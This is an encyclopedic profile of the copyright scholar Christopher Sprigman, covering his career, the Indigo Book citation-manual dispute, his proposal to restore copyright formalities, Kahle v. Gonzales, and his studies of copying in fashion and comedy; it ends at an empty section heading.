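# Christopher Jon Sprigman: career, copyright scholarship and public positions

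## Who is Christopher Sprigman, and what path did his career take?

Christopher Jon Sprigman is an American law professor who writes mainly about copyright. He is the Murray and Kathleen Bring Professor of Law at New York University (NYU) School of Law and co-directs its Engelberg Center on Innovation Law and Policy. He also led the drafting of the first Restatement of copyright law, a summary of the field meant mainly for judges, for the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of lawyers, judges and academics. For two decades he has argued that copyright often protects more than creativity needs. He first applied this argument to out-of-print books, then to fashion and food, and now to artificial intelligence. In a recent *Science* article with the law professor Pamela Samuelson and the economist Abhishek Nagaraj, he disputes that AI companies cause authors the kind of harm copyright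 law recognizes when AI-made works flood the market. He called this "basically just competition" in NYU Law's *AI less likely to harm human creative works than many believe*.

### The copyright basics

US copyright covers original expression that someone has written down, recorded or otherwise fixed, such as a novel, a song, a photograph or a computer program. It does not cover ideas, facts or systems. Copyright in a new work generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. For work that an employee makes for an employer, it lasts 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever is shorter. When the copyright expires, the work enters the public domain, and anyone may use it.

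To get or keep a copyright, authors once had to register the work, put a notice on published copies, and renew the copyright. These steps, which lawyers call formalities, made copyright an opt-in system. Congress began the change to automatic, or opt-out, protection in 1976 but dropped the renewal requirement only later, as Lessig (2026) recounts in *Zombie Copyright*.

Fair use permits some unlicensed copying. Judges decide each case by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market or value. The dispute over AI training depends largely on the fourth factor.

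### From history student to law professor

Sprigman took a roundabout route to academia. He earned a history degree from the University of Pennsylvania in 1988. According to NYU Law's *Introducing Christopher Sprigman*, he then worked at a publishing company, played guitar in several bands, travelled through East Asia and considered journalism. He graduated from the University of Chicago Law School in 1993 and spent the next year in Los Angeles as a law clerk, helping Judge Stephen Reinhardt of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit with research and drafting. From 1995 to 1998 he was an associate at the New York firm Davis Polk & Wardwell. He then left for Johannesburg, where he taught constitutional law at the University of the Witwatersrand and clerked for Justice Lourens Ackermann of South Africa's Constitutional Court, created only a few years earlier at the end of apartheid.

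He came back in 1999 to a job as appellate counsel in the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice. Appellate lawyers take over after a trial court has ruled. They question no witnesses and argue from the written record about whether the judge got the law right, so a great deal depends on the brief. The division's Appellate Section handles all its civil and criminal appeals and prepares its Supreme Court cases with the Solicitor General's Office, according to the Department of Justice's *Policy and Advocacy Program*. It also files amicus briefs, which are written arguments from a non-party, in selected private antitrust suits.

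His best-known case there was *United States v. Microsoft*. NYU Law's profile places him in the department while the case "was going to trial", but court papers document only his work on the appeal, which Microsoft brought in the D.C. Circuit after losing at trial. Sprigman was one of eight Justice Department lawyers on the government's brief, besides the advocates who argued the case, so his own contribution is hard to identify. The Department of Justice's *Response of the United States to Petitions for Permission to Appeal* records that in June 2001 the court upheld the finding of liability on one count, reversed it on another and sent a third back to the trial court. His law firm's biography of him calls the appeal "successful", which is fair for the central count, that Microsoft had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in PC operating systems, but generous given the results on the other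 two.

In 2001 he joined the Washington office of King & Spalding, where he made partner at 35. In 2003 he took a residential fellowship at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society under its founder, Lawrence Lessig. (Stanford CIS says he left practice that year, but his firm biography extends the partnership into 2004.) He gave himself four months to write an article for the academic job market, provided that Lessig thought it good enough. The article proposed bringing back copyright formalities, and he pursued the same cause in *Kahle v. Gonzales*, a failed constitutional challenge to automatic copyright. Lessig told NYU Law that scholars in the field saw the proposal at the time as "a crazy, radical idea".

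The University of Virginia School of Law hired Sprigman as an associate professor in 2005 and promoted him to full professor in 2010. While there he wrote *The Knockoff Economy* (2012) with Kal Raustiala, about industries that innovate despite widespread copying. He moved to NYU in 2013, where he teaches intellectual property, antitrust, torts and comparative constitutional law. His firm biography, Lex Lumina's *Christopher J. Sprigman*, also lists policy work on a National Academies committee on copyright and innovation, on the advisory board of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, and, from 2013 to 2016, on the board of Creative Commons, the nonprofit that writes free licences for authors who want to share their work. His sympathies were therefore already public when the American Law Institute made him Reporter, the scholar who leads the drafting, for its copyright Restatement in 2015.

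### Law practice and clients

Sprigman never entirely gave up practicing law. He was counsel to the large New York firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett from 2015 to 2021, and then became a founding partner of Lex Lumina, a small intellectual property firm with several law professors among its lawyers. The firm's biography of him is undated, and most of its latest entries are from 2021, so it may not reflect his current work.

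Sprigman has more often represented clients accused of infringement. He represented Spotify in several suits over its alleged failure to license musical compositions, and an artist in a dispute with Katy Perry's company over the "Left Shark" from her 2015 Super Bowl show. He and his partner Rhett Millsaps also represented Mason Rothschild, whom the fashion house Hermès sued for trademark infringement over digital artworks based on its Birkin bag. But he also sued the publisher John Wiley & Sons for copyright and trademark infringement on behalf of Great Minds, an education company on whose board he sits, and won part of the case before it settled.

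Sprigman's firm, Lex Lumina, once represented Meta, which has a large stake in the AI copyright questions he writes about. In September 2023 his colleague Mark Lemley and lawyers from the firm Cooley asked a court to dismiss most of *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors objected to Meta's training its Llama model on their books. In the same case, the judge later raised the market dilution theory that Sprigman attacks in *Science*. Lex Lumina's announcement mentions Lemley but not Sprigman, and nothing in it suggests that Sprigman worked on the case.

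Lemley has since dropped Meta as a client in protest at its conduct, but he maintains that the company is on the right side of the copyright dispute. In Legal Futures' *Lawyer “fires” Meta as client over “descent into Neo-Nazi madness”*, another partner, Mark McKenna, recalls that the founders agreed to take only cases they "felt good about", in terms of both the law and the client. If the firm has kept to that, its lawyers' convictions may influence which clients they take at least as much as the clients influence those convictions.

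### The Supreme Court

Sprigman also writes about the Supreme Court, more harshly than he writes about copyright doctrine. Slate's *Recently by Christopher Jon Sprigman* lists an October 2018 exchange with the law professor Daniel Hemel on whether progressives should "wage war" on the Court, along with a piece by Sprigman alone whose headline describes the Court as "presently expendable". In September 2020 he followed with "How to Save the Law Without Packing the Court". His longest defense of a way to limit the Court concerns Congress's power over jurisdiction. Article III of the Constitution allows Congress to make exceptions to the Court's power to hear appeals. In a 2020 law review article, *Congress's Article III Power and the Process of Constitutional Change*, he argued that Congress may use an ordinary statute to take particular constitutional questions away from the courts, which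 would give elected legislators the last word on them. The risk is that a majority could close the courts to the people whose rights it was violating, and the Supreme Court has never settled how far the power goes. Sprigman also criticizes how the Court explains its decisions. *Two-and-a-Half Cheers for Cotropia and Gibson on Cox v. Sony* (Sprigman, 2026) reviews an article on *Cox v. Sony*, a ruling that narrowed internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. He is persuaded by the article's argument that the Court got the big questions right, but he faults the opinion for its "absence of reasoning" and thinks a court that hears only about 60 cases a year should do better.

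### The Engelberg Center and a free casebook

NYU's Engelberg Center describes its purpose as bringing scholars and policymakers together to study which laws and policies best support innovation (Engelberg Center, 2022). It has an executive director, fellows and visiting scholars, and it houses projects such as Library Futures, which works on libraries' rights in digital material, and Knowing Machines, which studies the data behind machine learning. Sprigman is one of several faculty co-directors, so the center's work is not his alone, but he has used it as a base for his own projects that put his views into practice.

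Sprigman and his NYU colleague Jeanne Fromer wrote *Copyright Law: Cases and Materials*, a casebook (the standard type of American law textbook, made up of edited court opinions with commentary) that is free to students. The Engelberg Center's *Chris Sprigman* dates it to 2022. Commercial casebooks can cost more than $200.

### The Indigo Book

The other project took on *The Bluebook*, the manual from which American law students learn to cite cases, statutes and articles. Student-run law reviews at Harvard, Columbia, Yale and Pennsylvania publish it. According to the ABA Journal's *Legal minds differ on whether The Bluebook is subject to copyright protection*, the dispute began when Frank Bennett, an academic at Nagoya University in Japan, wanted to add the Bluebook format to Zotero, a free citation program. The publishers' lawyers at Ropes & Gray objected that the manual's examples and explanations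 were under copyright. Bennett took the matter to Carl Malamud, who runs Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that puts legal materials online, and the letters that followed caught Sprigman's attention.

He replied to the lawyers in October 2014 that nobody had ever renewed the copyright on the tenth edition, published in 1958. Above the Law's *Is the Bluebook About to Be Killed Off* (2014) quotes his letter. Under the old rules, a copyright from 1958 lapsed after 28 years unless the owner renewed it, so the tenth edition had been in the public domain since the end of 1986. (The ABA Journal makes a different claim, that the edition was "never copyrighted".) The Engelberg Center and Public.Resource.Org would use the edition to build a free alternative, with the working title Baby Blue.

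The 1958 edition was only about a quarter the size of the current one, so most of the work remained. A team of NYU students did the bulk of it. They worked out what each rule required, then restated it more simply in their own words with new examples. Where a rule could be expressed in only one way, they kept roughly the same words and relied on the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect an expression if protecting it would also protect the underlying idea. Sprigman explained the method in *Baby Blue*, an interview with JIPEL, an NYU student law journal. He argued that a citation system is not copyrightable at all and that the publishers' right in their own wording is "very thin".

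Sprigman's second argument was weaker. He said that courts require the Bluebook, so everyone should have equal access to it, including prisoners who write their own briefs. Peter Martin, a former dean of Cornell's law school, told the ABA Journal that very few courts require it, and he called Malamud's version of the claim, that the manual amounts to an edict of government, "a real stretch". Martin also thought that copyright protects the Bluebook as a book. But he agreed with Sprigman that Baby Blue was permissible, because explaining how to cite in Bluebook style doesn't copy anyone's text.

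The Harvard Law Review Association, represented by Ropes & Gray, was conciliatory at first. The publishers put editions up to the fifteenth on their website and promised more. A year later, Sprigman said he had not seen "a lot of action". On Christmas Eve 2015, with a release apparently days away, the association's lawyer asked for an advance copy to check for infringement (Brody, 2015). He also demanded that the title not contain the word "blue", arguing that readers might confuse the two manuals, and wanted an answer by December 28. More than 120 Yale law students signed a letter backing the project, although their school's law journal was one of the publishers.

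Baby Blue came out under that name in February 2016. Eight weeks later Malamud (2016) told the association that its threats were baseless, that he and Sprigman had no interest in litigation, and that the manual had been renamed *The Indigo Book*. The dispute never went beyond letters, so no court ruled on the copyright or trademark claim. A second edition (Sprigman and Romig, 2021) also covers how citation practice differs between jurisdictions.

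The authors released the original edition under a Creative Commons dedication that gives up their rights and lets anyone copy or improve the text. They had to do so expressly because their manual was under copyright as soon as they wrote it. The 1958 Bluebook, by contrast, had entered the public domain because its owners never renewed its copyright.

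## What did he want to change about copyright registration and renewal, and why did Kahle v. Gonzales fail?

For most of US history, a copyright came in two terms, and the owner had to claim each one. The first copyright act, in 1790, gave 14 years and let the owner renew for another 14. Congress lengthened the first term to 28 years in 1831 and the second to 28 in 1909, according to the New York Public Library's *U.S. Copyright History 1923–1964* (2019). Sprigman thought the country lost something valuable when it abandoned this system.

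### How copyright became automatic

The 1976 Copyright Act, which took effect in January 1978, gave new works a single automatic term of the author's life plus 50 years and made registration voluntary. According to the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026), notice remained mandatory until March 1, 1989, when the United States joined the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Older copyrights stayed on the two-term system, with a longer second term. In 1992 Congress made renewal automatic for works first copyrighted from 1964 through 1977, and in 1998 the Copyright Term Extension Act added 20 years to both existing and new copyrights.

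Under the dates in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Extension of Copyright Terms*, the copyrights on two American films released a year apart can expire 68 years apart, even if both films carried proper copyright notices and neither owner filed for renewal. A 1963 film came up for renewal in 1991 and, without a filing, entered the public domain at the end of that year, after 28 years. A 1964 film would have followed at the end of 1992, but Congress made renewal automatic that June. The 1964 film therefore got a second term, which the 1998 act lengthened to 67 years, so copyright now protects it through 2059.

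Under the old rules, most works, like the 1963 film, had no copyright beyond the first term. In a 2007 post, *9th Circuit rejects constitutional challenge to copyright laws in Kahle v. Gonzales*, Sprigman wrote that as much as 90% of published works never entered copyright, and that owners let over 85% of the rest lapse after the first term. The 90% figure looks high, since a 2004 brief that he and his co-counsel filed, excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Plaintiffs file brief in opposition to government's motion to dismiss*, put that share at "perhaps as much as half".

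The renewal figure has better support, but renewal rates varied widely between kinds of work. Carlstone, in *Copyright Renewal of U.S. Books Published in 1932*, cites a 1960 Copyright Office study in which owners had renewed about 3.5 percent of works from 1883 and nearly 15 percent of those that came due around 1959. These totals include tobacco advertisements and product manuals as well as novels. For books published in 1932, Carlstone puts the rate at 26 to 33 percent, well above the 7 percent usually cited. So the old system released most books into the public domain after 28 years, but far from all, and books were a large part of what Sprigman's future clients wanted to put online.

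### What "Reform(aliz)ing Copyright" proposed

*Reform(aliz)ing Copyright*, which Sprigman wrote during his Stanford fellowship, starts from the usual American justification for copyright, that an exclusive right encourages people to create because they can profit from it. This incentive works only for authors who expect to earn something from the right. Registration and renewal cost little, but owners who expected to earn nothing from a work mostly didn't bother. These formalities therefore limited protection mostly to works their owners thought were worth protecting, without an official having to guess which those were. They also left a public record of who owned what, so someone who wanted to reprint a book could find out whether it was still under copyright and whom to ask.

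Automatic copyright meant that works were protected even if their owners never asked for it, and it removed most of the public record of who owned what. Sprigman argued that this may have mattered more than the longer terms, which had drawn nearly all the attention. A long term does limited damage if it covers only works whose owners asked for protection, but automatic copyright also covers pamphlets and training films that stopped earning money decades ago. Their owners gain nothing from the right, yet anyone who wants to reuse the works must still get permission, and finding whoever can grant it may cost more than the use is worth. Sometimes nobody can find the owner, and the work is then called an orphan. Sprigman allowed that Congress may have had good reasons for its approach in 1976, when copying and distribution were so expensive that copyright was seldom the main obstacle to reuse,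 but cheap digital copying had since made it one.

Sprigman did not want to restore the old rules. Doing so would have put the United States in breach of the Berne Convention, and the rules had been harsh, since an author could lose a copyright through a clerical error. Phenomenal World (2019) quotes the law professor John Kernochan calling this forfeiture "barbaric in its impact", and gives the Harvard Law Review Association, one of the Bluebook's publishers, as an example of a sophisticated owner that made a mistake under the rules.

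Sprigman instead proposed a default licence. Owners who did not register would keep their copyright, but if someone used the work without permission, they could collect only a small fixed sum, roughly what registration would have cost. If that sum were $50, an owner who hoped to license a work for $5,000 would register, and could then set a price or refuse permission. An owner who expected to earn only $10 would not register, and would gain if someone used the work and paid the $50. Valuable works would be listed in a public register under their owners' names, and people could use the rest for a small fee.

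The scheme's weak point is that it treats failure to register as a sign that a work is worthless. An owner may also fail to register because she has never heard of the rule, or because the work finds its audience only years later. A photographer who publishes thousands of pictures can't tell in advance which will matter, and at $50 each she could not afford to register them all. Some people also want to keep a work out of circulation for reasons unrelated to money. Sprigman later conceded, about a milder version of the idea, that failure to register is an imperfect signal, but argued that it can still be useful. That is fair for abandoned works, but it doesn't help the photographer much.

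### The Berne objection

Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention provides that "the enjoyment and the exercise" of an author's rights "shall not be subject to any formality". The ban protects only foreign works, so a country may impose formalities on its own authors. Governments rarely want to treat their own citizens worse than foreigners, but Tushnet notes that the United States dropped the requirement to register before suing only for foreign works, so it still applies to domestic ones.

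Sprigman replies by citing the rest of the same article, which leaves the "means of redress" to the law of the country where the owner seeks protection. He reads Berne as governing rights and leaving remedies to each country. On that reading, a formality violates the treaty if it determines whether a copyright exists or whether the owner can sue, but not if it determines only what a winning owner may collect. The default licence would therefore be allowed, because it limits only the payment.

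Jane Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia, reads the clause differently. Ginsburg (2016) takes "enjoyment" to mean a right's existence and scope, and "exercise" to mean its enforcement. On that reading, the treaty seems to forbid a rule that weakens enforcement for owners who don't register. She thinks governments should encourage voluntary registers. In earlier work she also argued that the treaty's drafters, meeting in Berlin in 1908, assumed that an owner who won could get an injunction, a court order to stop the infringement.

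In *Berne's Vanishing Ban on Formalities* (2013), Sprigman answered that argument by defending a milder formality than his own default licence. Owners of unregistered works could still recover what a reasonable licence would have cost, but they could not get an injunction or the infringer's profits. He pointed out that US law already departs from the automatic injunctions of 1908. In *eBay v. MercExchange*, a 2006 patent case, the Supreme Court held that an owner who wins must still show that money would be inadequate before getting an injunction. US law also denies attorneys' fees and statutory damages (sums set by law that need no proof of loss) to owners who registered too late. If Berne forbids conditions on remedies, the United States has been in breach for years.

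He then made a similar case about TRIPS, the World Trade Organization agreement that lets countries enforce Berne's standards through trade disputes. TRIPS provides that judges "shall have the authority" to order injunctions, but not that every owner must be able to get one. Sprigman accepted that a country could not abolish injunctions altogether and rely on money alone.

Sprigman has the stronger argument on injunctions. It is hard to find anything in the treaty text that separates a rule denying injunctions to a whole class of owners in advance from a judge weighing one owner's circumstances, as *eBay* requires, though the two do differ. The default licence is easier to challenge, partly because he wrote that limiting a remedy leaves the right intact so long as "some substantial remedy, like money damages, remains". Few people would call the remedy substantial if a studio filmed an unregistered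 foreign novel and owed the author only the price of a registration form. He acknowledged that opponents might find the no-injunctions rule easier to accept.

The proposal that Lessig remembered as crazy and radical did receive attention. *Copyright Formalities in the Internet Age* (2013) notes that the UK's Intellectual Property Office cited Sprigman's article in its 2009 copyright strategy. In April 2013 a Berkeley law center borrowed the article's title for a conference. Samuelson, later Sprigman's co-author in *Science*, summarized the conference for US officials and urged them to give copyright owners stronger reasons to register.

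### The archives that sued

In 2004, before the *Stanford Law Review* had published the article, Sprigman, Lessig and Jennifer Granick, another lawyer at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, sued the government on behalf of two archives rather than wait for Congress. The case began as *Kahle v. Ashcroft* and became *Kahle v. Gonzales* when the Attorney General changed. Brewster Kahle's Internet Archive stored billions of web pages and was helping to scan a million books for free reading online. Richard Prelinger's film archive collected advertising, educational, industrial and amateur films. Granick, in *Appellants' Opening Brief*, put its holdings at over 10% of all such films made between 1927 and 1987.

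Both archives wanted to share old works that no longer earned money, and both ran into the problem Sprigman described in his article. According to Sprigman, the difficulty of tracing owners had largely confined the book project to government documents, old texts, and books from India and China. The plaintiffs loosely called the missing books orphans. Granick's brief applied the word to works that were under copyright, out of print and generally unavailable. A book can fit this definition even if its publisher is easy to find, so the definition probably made the problem look larger than it was.

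Sprigman's role is clearer here than in the Microsoft appeal. He was one of three lawyers named for the archives. The brief's central claim was that Congress had replaced an opt-in system with an opt-out one, and his article, which the brief cited, made the same claim.

### "Traditional contours"

The legal theory came from *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), in which Lessig argued that the 1998 copyright term extension was unconstitutional and lost in the Supreme Court by seven votes to two. The Court said that copyright already makes room for free speech by leaving ideas free for anyone to use and by permitting fair use. It added that a law needs no further First Amendment review where Congress "has not altered the traditional contours of copyright protection".

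The archives inferred from that sentence that a law changing the traditional contours of copyright should face review, and that the government would have to justify the burden on speech. The requirement that owners ask for copyright had lasted 186 years and was among the most traditional features of the American system. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the Court had said when review is unnecessary but not when it is required. The larger problem was that nobody knew what counted as a contour. The government said that the phrase covered only the two protections the Court had named.

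Judge Maxine Chesney dismissed the case in November 2004. She rejected the government's narrow reading, which Stanford CIS treated as a small but significant win, but held that "mere 'formalities'" could not be traditional contours. She ruled before trial, so the archives never got to present their evidence on how much the formalities had mattered. She also rejected three other claims under the Constitution's Copyright Clause, which allows Congress to grant copyright only for "limited Times" and to promote progress.

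### Why the appeal failed

The Ninth Circuit affirmed in January 2007, in an eight-page opinion by Judge Jerome Farris. It accepted that the end of renewal had greatly lengthened the average copyright and reduced the flow of works into the public domain. But the plaintiffs had challenged the 1992 renewal law only as it applied to works from 1964 to 1977, and the panel reasoned that Congress had given those works the same treatment as newer ones, which no longer needed renewal. The panel considered the matter settled by *Eldred*, in which the Supreme Court had already approved of putting existing and future copyrights on an equal footing, and said the plaintiffs were trying to "tangentially relitigate Eldred".

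Sprigman complained angrily that Farris never said whether the move from opt-in to opt-out had changed a traditional contour, or how a court could tell. "One may read this opinion carefully and in good faith and yet learn nothing," he wrote. In a longer version for Public Knowledge, he called the opinion "simply indefensible" and said the oral argument had left him with the impression that the judges had not understood the briefs, or perhaps even read them.

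He was right that *Eldred* and *Kahle* did not raise exactly the same issue. The copyright lawyer William Patry (2007), in *Kahle*, made the same point and observed that the panel had treated the two issues as effectively the same. But the archives had made that easy, because two of their claims attacked the length of copyright, which was the subject of *Eldred*. Granick's brief also ended by asking the appeals court to reconsider what the Supreme Court had decided in *Eldred*, which no lower court can do. Hilden (2007), in *How Much Can the Government Revise Copyright*, sympathized with the free speech claim and suggested that the lawyers should have brought it alone. She also thought it faced a deeper obstacle, because First Amendment law has traditionally favored people who speak in their own words over people who want to reuse someone else's.

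The panel issued an amended opinion in May. Sprigman had a "faint" hope that a larger group of the court's judges would rehear the case, but no judge asked for a vote on rehearing, according to the order in the Ninth Circuit's *Kahle v. Gonzales* (2007). Only the Supreme Court could still take the case, and by then the archives had an unexpected argument for why it should.

### Golan v. Holder

The same Stanford center also backed *Golan v. Gonzales*, brought by conductors, film distributors and others who relied on public domain works. In 1994 Congress had restored copyright in many foreign works, including some that had lost protection because their owners missed an American formality. On September 4, 2007 the Tenth Circuit held that the 1994 law did alter the traditional contours of copyright. The court cited a "bedrock principle" that works in the public domain stay there, and sent the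 case back to the trial court for First Amendment review, as Arnold & Porter (2007) reported.

Sprigman (2007) wrote about *Golan v. Gonzales* close to midnight that evening, "And we have won!" His "we" puts him on the plaintiffs' side, but Lessig is listed first among their lawyers, and it is unclear how much Sprigman himself worked on the case.

The archives told the Supreme Court that two appeals courts now disagreed about what *Eldred* meant, a common reason for it to take a case. The government replied that the rulings were "in tension" but did not conflict, according to Karl, in *CIS Petitions for Review in Kahle*. This argument had some merit, since taking a work out of the public domain differs from keeping it from entering. In January 2008 the Court declined to hear *Kahle*, without deciding whether the Ninth Circuit had been right.

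The trial court in *Golan* ruled for the plaintiffs in 2009, but the Tenth Circuit reversed in 2010. In January 2012, in *Golan v. Holder*, the Supreme Court upheld the restoration law by six votes to two. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote the opinion, as she had in *Eldred*. She said that the "traditional contours" were the freedom to use ideas and the fair use defense, and that the Tenth Circuit had read the phrase too broadly. Justices Stephen Breyer and Samuel Alito dissented, partly because of the cost of tracing the owners of old works.

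The decision defeated almost all of the constitutional argument in *Kahle*. Registration and renewal affect neither fair use nor the freedom to use ideas, so on the Court's reading Congress could drop them without triggering any special review. In 2007 Karl, in *Government Seeks Rehearing in Golan*, had dismissed the government's two-part test as one the Supreme Court "has already rejected in Eldred". The decision made that test law and undid Chesney's small win for the archives.

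But *Golan* did not affect the policy argument. Congress can still adopt a default licence or a no-injunctions rule, subject to the dispute over Berne. Sprigman had also been working on policy. In March 2005, while the *Kahle* appeal was pending, he co-signed *"Orphan Works" Comments* (Lessig, Granick and colleagues, 2005), a submission to the Copyright Office on the problem of orphan works.

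## What do The Knockoff Economy and his experiments show about copying and creativity?

When he argued for formalities, Sprigman accepted the usual justification for copyright and objected only to how widely the law applied it. He soon began to question the justification itself. According to that justification, writing a novel or designing a machine costs a great deal but copying one costs little, so a copier can undercut the creator and still make a profit. Creators who expect this won't invest, and the public gets fewer new works than it would have been willing to pay for. Copyrights and patents are meant to solve this problem by letting creators prevent copying for a limited time.

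The argument depends on the assumption that copying reduces creators' returns enough to discourage them from creating. To test this, Sprigman looked for industries where people copy freely.

### Fashion and the piracy paradox

Sprigman first studied copying in fashion, with Kal Raustiala, a childhood friend who teaches law at UCLA. In the US, trademark protects a fashion house's brand name and copyright protects the pattern printed on its fabric, but anyone may copy the cut of a dress. In *The Piracy Paradox*, Raustiala and Sprigman (2006) pointed out that this had not ruined the business. American clothing companies took in more than $173 billion in 2004, well above the combined revenues of film, book publishing and recorded music. Some readers of the draft objected that a film contains more creative work than a shirt. Raustiala and Sprigman replied that they knew of no reliable way to measure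 this, and that fashion was so large that its total creative content would still be high.

In Raustiala and Sprigman's explanation, some buyers seek status through clothes that set them apart, and a design stops doing that once everybody has it. Copying spreads a design faster, so these buyers tire of it sooner and look for something new, an effect the two called "induced obsolescence".

Their example is the Ugg, an Australian sheepskin boot that fashionable women wore in 2003 and 2004. Other firms copied it, and soon it was widely worn, even by men. In August 2004 a gossip site called the boots a "human rights violation". By early 2005 a writer was repeating a magazine's story that shop assistants had laughed at the actress Demi Moore for still wearing them. The first people to wear Uggs moved on to other designs, which firms could copy in turn. The designer Miuccia Prada described her part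 in the cycle: "We let others copy us. And when they do, we drop it."

Shoppers also learn what the current trend is from copying, an effect Sprigman and Kal Raustiala called "anchoring". In spring 2005, dozens or perhaps hundreds of versions of a loose, tiered "bohemian" skirt appeared. Shoppers who saw the skirt in many store windows knew to buy it that season and, later, to stop wearing it.

The Ugg story comes from press commentary, without sales figures. It shows that fashionable people dropped a boot after it spread, but not that its maker earned more as a result. The next boot may come from a rival. The authors conceded that copying can hurt particular designers, but thought most would put up with it because the house that sets a trend one season often follows someone else's the next. (Sprigman's later argument about AI works also separates lost sales from legal harm.)

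Sprigman and Kal Raustiala's main claim was that copying benefits the fashion industry, "or at least piracy is not very harmful." The weaker version has good support, since designers have kept producing new clothes through decades of copying. Supporting the stronger version would require a comparison with a place where copying is illegal.

Europe offers a rough test of whether legal protection changes how the fashion industry behaves. Since a 1998 directive, designers there have been able to register clothing designs for up to 25 years of protection. Raustiala and Sprigman searched the EU-wide register for a 22-month period in 2004 and 2005 and found 1,631 clothing registrations. They counted at most about 800 of these as fashion designs; many of the others covered T-shirts with logos, sportswear or work clothes. They also found few lawsuits and plenty of copying, some of it by European chains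 such as Zara and H&M, and concluded that the industry behaves much the same under European and American law.

The register is a poor measure of how much designers rely on the law, however, because EU law also protects unregistered designs if the owner can prove copying. The European evidence supports the claim that the industry can tolerate copying. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the freedom to copy drives the fashion cycle, because the American rule can't be doing much to speed up fashion if designers behave the same way whether or not copying is legal.

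### Should the law ban close copies?

Some designers wanted protection anyway. Between 2006 and 2012, members of Congress introduced seven bills to provide it (listed in Raustiala and Sprigman, 2021), but none passed. Sprigman submitted to Congress written testimony on the first bill, along with the fashion article.

The most important criticism came from two law professors, Hemphill and Suk, whose *The Law, Culture, and Economics of Fashion* (2009) argued for protection against close copies only, a narrower rule than general copyright in clothing. In their model, people use clothes both to join a trend and to stand out within it. A designer who makes her own version of a fashionable tiered skirt serves both wishes. A factory that copies her skirt stitch for stitch makes it cheaper but doesn't add to the range of choice. They also argued that protecting trademarks but not designs pushes firms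 away from expressive design and toward status and luxury. Raustiala and Sprigman had themselves suggested that copying might explain why more designers seemed to be putting their trademarks on the outside of clothes.

The two sides disagree most about how much close copies contribute to the cycle. In their 2006 article, Raustiala and Sprigman argue that better copies spread a design faster and lead fashionable buyers to abandon it sooner, so a ban on close copies would remove the most effective ones. But they also write that many "copies" are new garments that borrow elements of the original, and that this borrowing is enough for anchoring. A narrow ban would still allow those garments, so much of the process that Raustiala and Sprigman describe would continue.

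In *The Piracy Paradox Revisited*, Raustiala and Sprigman (2009) welcomed the article by their critics, Hemphill and Suk, but restated the paradox. In *Reply*, Hemphill and Suk (2009) insisted on the distinction between remixing and piracy, recalling Lessig's frustration that people had mistaken his defense of remixing for a defense of piracy. They are right that the two differ, but judges would still have to decide where one ends and the other begins. One of Raustiala and Sprigman's own European examples is a shoe that differs from the original in some details but that they thought would probably still infringe.

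By 2021 complaints about copying had shifted to the environmental damage, working conditions and social effects of "fast fashion", cheap clothing that chains design and replace very quickly. In *Faster Fashion*, Raustiala and Sprigman (2021) answered that rapid copying is old, quoting a 1916 complaint that copies of an expensive design "appeared within forty-eight hours." They also argued in the abstract that these harms are not unique to fashion and that governments should address them through broader policies, not intellectual property law. That remedy is sensible, since a labor or environmental law can cover every garment, copied or not. But their argument doesn't entirely separate the harms from the copying. If copying makes people buy more clothes than they need, as they wrote in their 2006 article, the waste comes from the same process that benefits the industry. Raustiala and Sprigman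 had said in 2006 that they did not know whether faster change was good for consumers.

### How comedians punish joke theft

Stand-up comedians depend on new material too, but they don't tolerate copying. Copyright covers jokes in principle, yet Oliar and Sprigman (2008), in *There's No Free Laugh (Anymore)*, found no infringement suits between rival comedians. Most comedians can't afford to sue. A thief can also claim he thought of the joke himself, or reword it and keep only the idea, which copyright doesn't protect.

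To find out what comedians do instead, Sprigman and Dotan Oliar, a colleague at Virginia, interviewed 19 of them by telephone. They picked half at random from a list on Comedy Central's website and found the rest through a MySpace group or personal contacts. They warned that the sample might not be representative, but the answers were consistent and matched what comedians had said in print and online.

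A comedian who thinks a rival has taken his joke usually starts by talking to him. He points out the similarity and says how long he has been telling the joke. Often one of them agrees to drop it, or they agree not to tell it on the same bill. If that fails, the victim tells other comedians and asks them not to work with the thief, and booking agents may stop taking the thief's calls. One interviewee discovered that another comedian had performed ten minutes of his act word for word at a club in Akron. He went on stage, told the audience, and gave a better performance of the same ten minutes. The club fired the other man. Violence is rare, and none of the interviewees had taken part in any or seen it, though several sympathized with comedians who had hit a thief.

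The rules that comedians enforce are stricter than copyright in several ways. They protect ideas as well as wording. Ownership never expires, and comedians recognize no exception as clear as fair use. If one person thinks of the premise and another supplies the punchline, the first owns the whole joke, whereas copyright law would treat them as joint owners. A comedian who sells a joke, usually by oral agreement, is not allowed to say publicly that he wrote it.

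These rules work badly against a star who steals jokes. A club owner may not care where the jokes came from if the star can fill the room, and a less famous comedian gains little by refusing to share a bill with someone who doesn't need him. Audiences mostly don't care either. Interviewees who thought some fans did care estimated that 10 to 20 percent did. Theft is also reportedly more common on cruise ships and at corporate events, where other comedians are less likely to be watching. Oliar and Sprigman saw "no reason to suspect, absent more data," that the system was underperforming, but they were writing when shaming videos on YouTube were still new. Pham returns to the question in *Standing Up for Stand-Up* because social media has since changed the setting.

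The article's history supports Sprigman's general position less well than its interviews do. From vaudeville until about 1960, comedians had no effective rules against theft. They told stock jokes about mothers-in-law and worked on their delivery, which was harder to steal. As rules against theft took hold, comedians began to write more original and personal material. Oliar and Sprigman accepted that the earlier period showed signs of the failure that the standard theory predicts, at least in joke writing. They concluded that protection affects the kind of work people make as well as the amount, and returned to this point in *From Corn to Norms* (Oliar and Sprigman, 2009).

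It is harder to show that the rules caused the change in style. *Of Coase and Comics, or, The Comedy of Copyright*, a response by the law professor Michael Madison, argues for looking beyond comedians' norms to the entertainment market, particularly record albums. Albums let fans hear a routine at home and recognize it more easily when someone else performs it. They could therefore have encouraged both original material and the rules against stealing it.

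### What *The Knockoff Economy* adds

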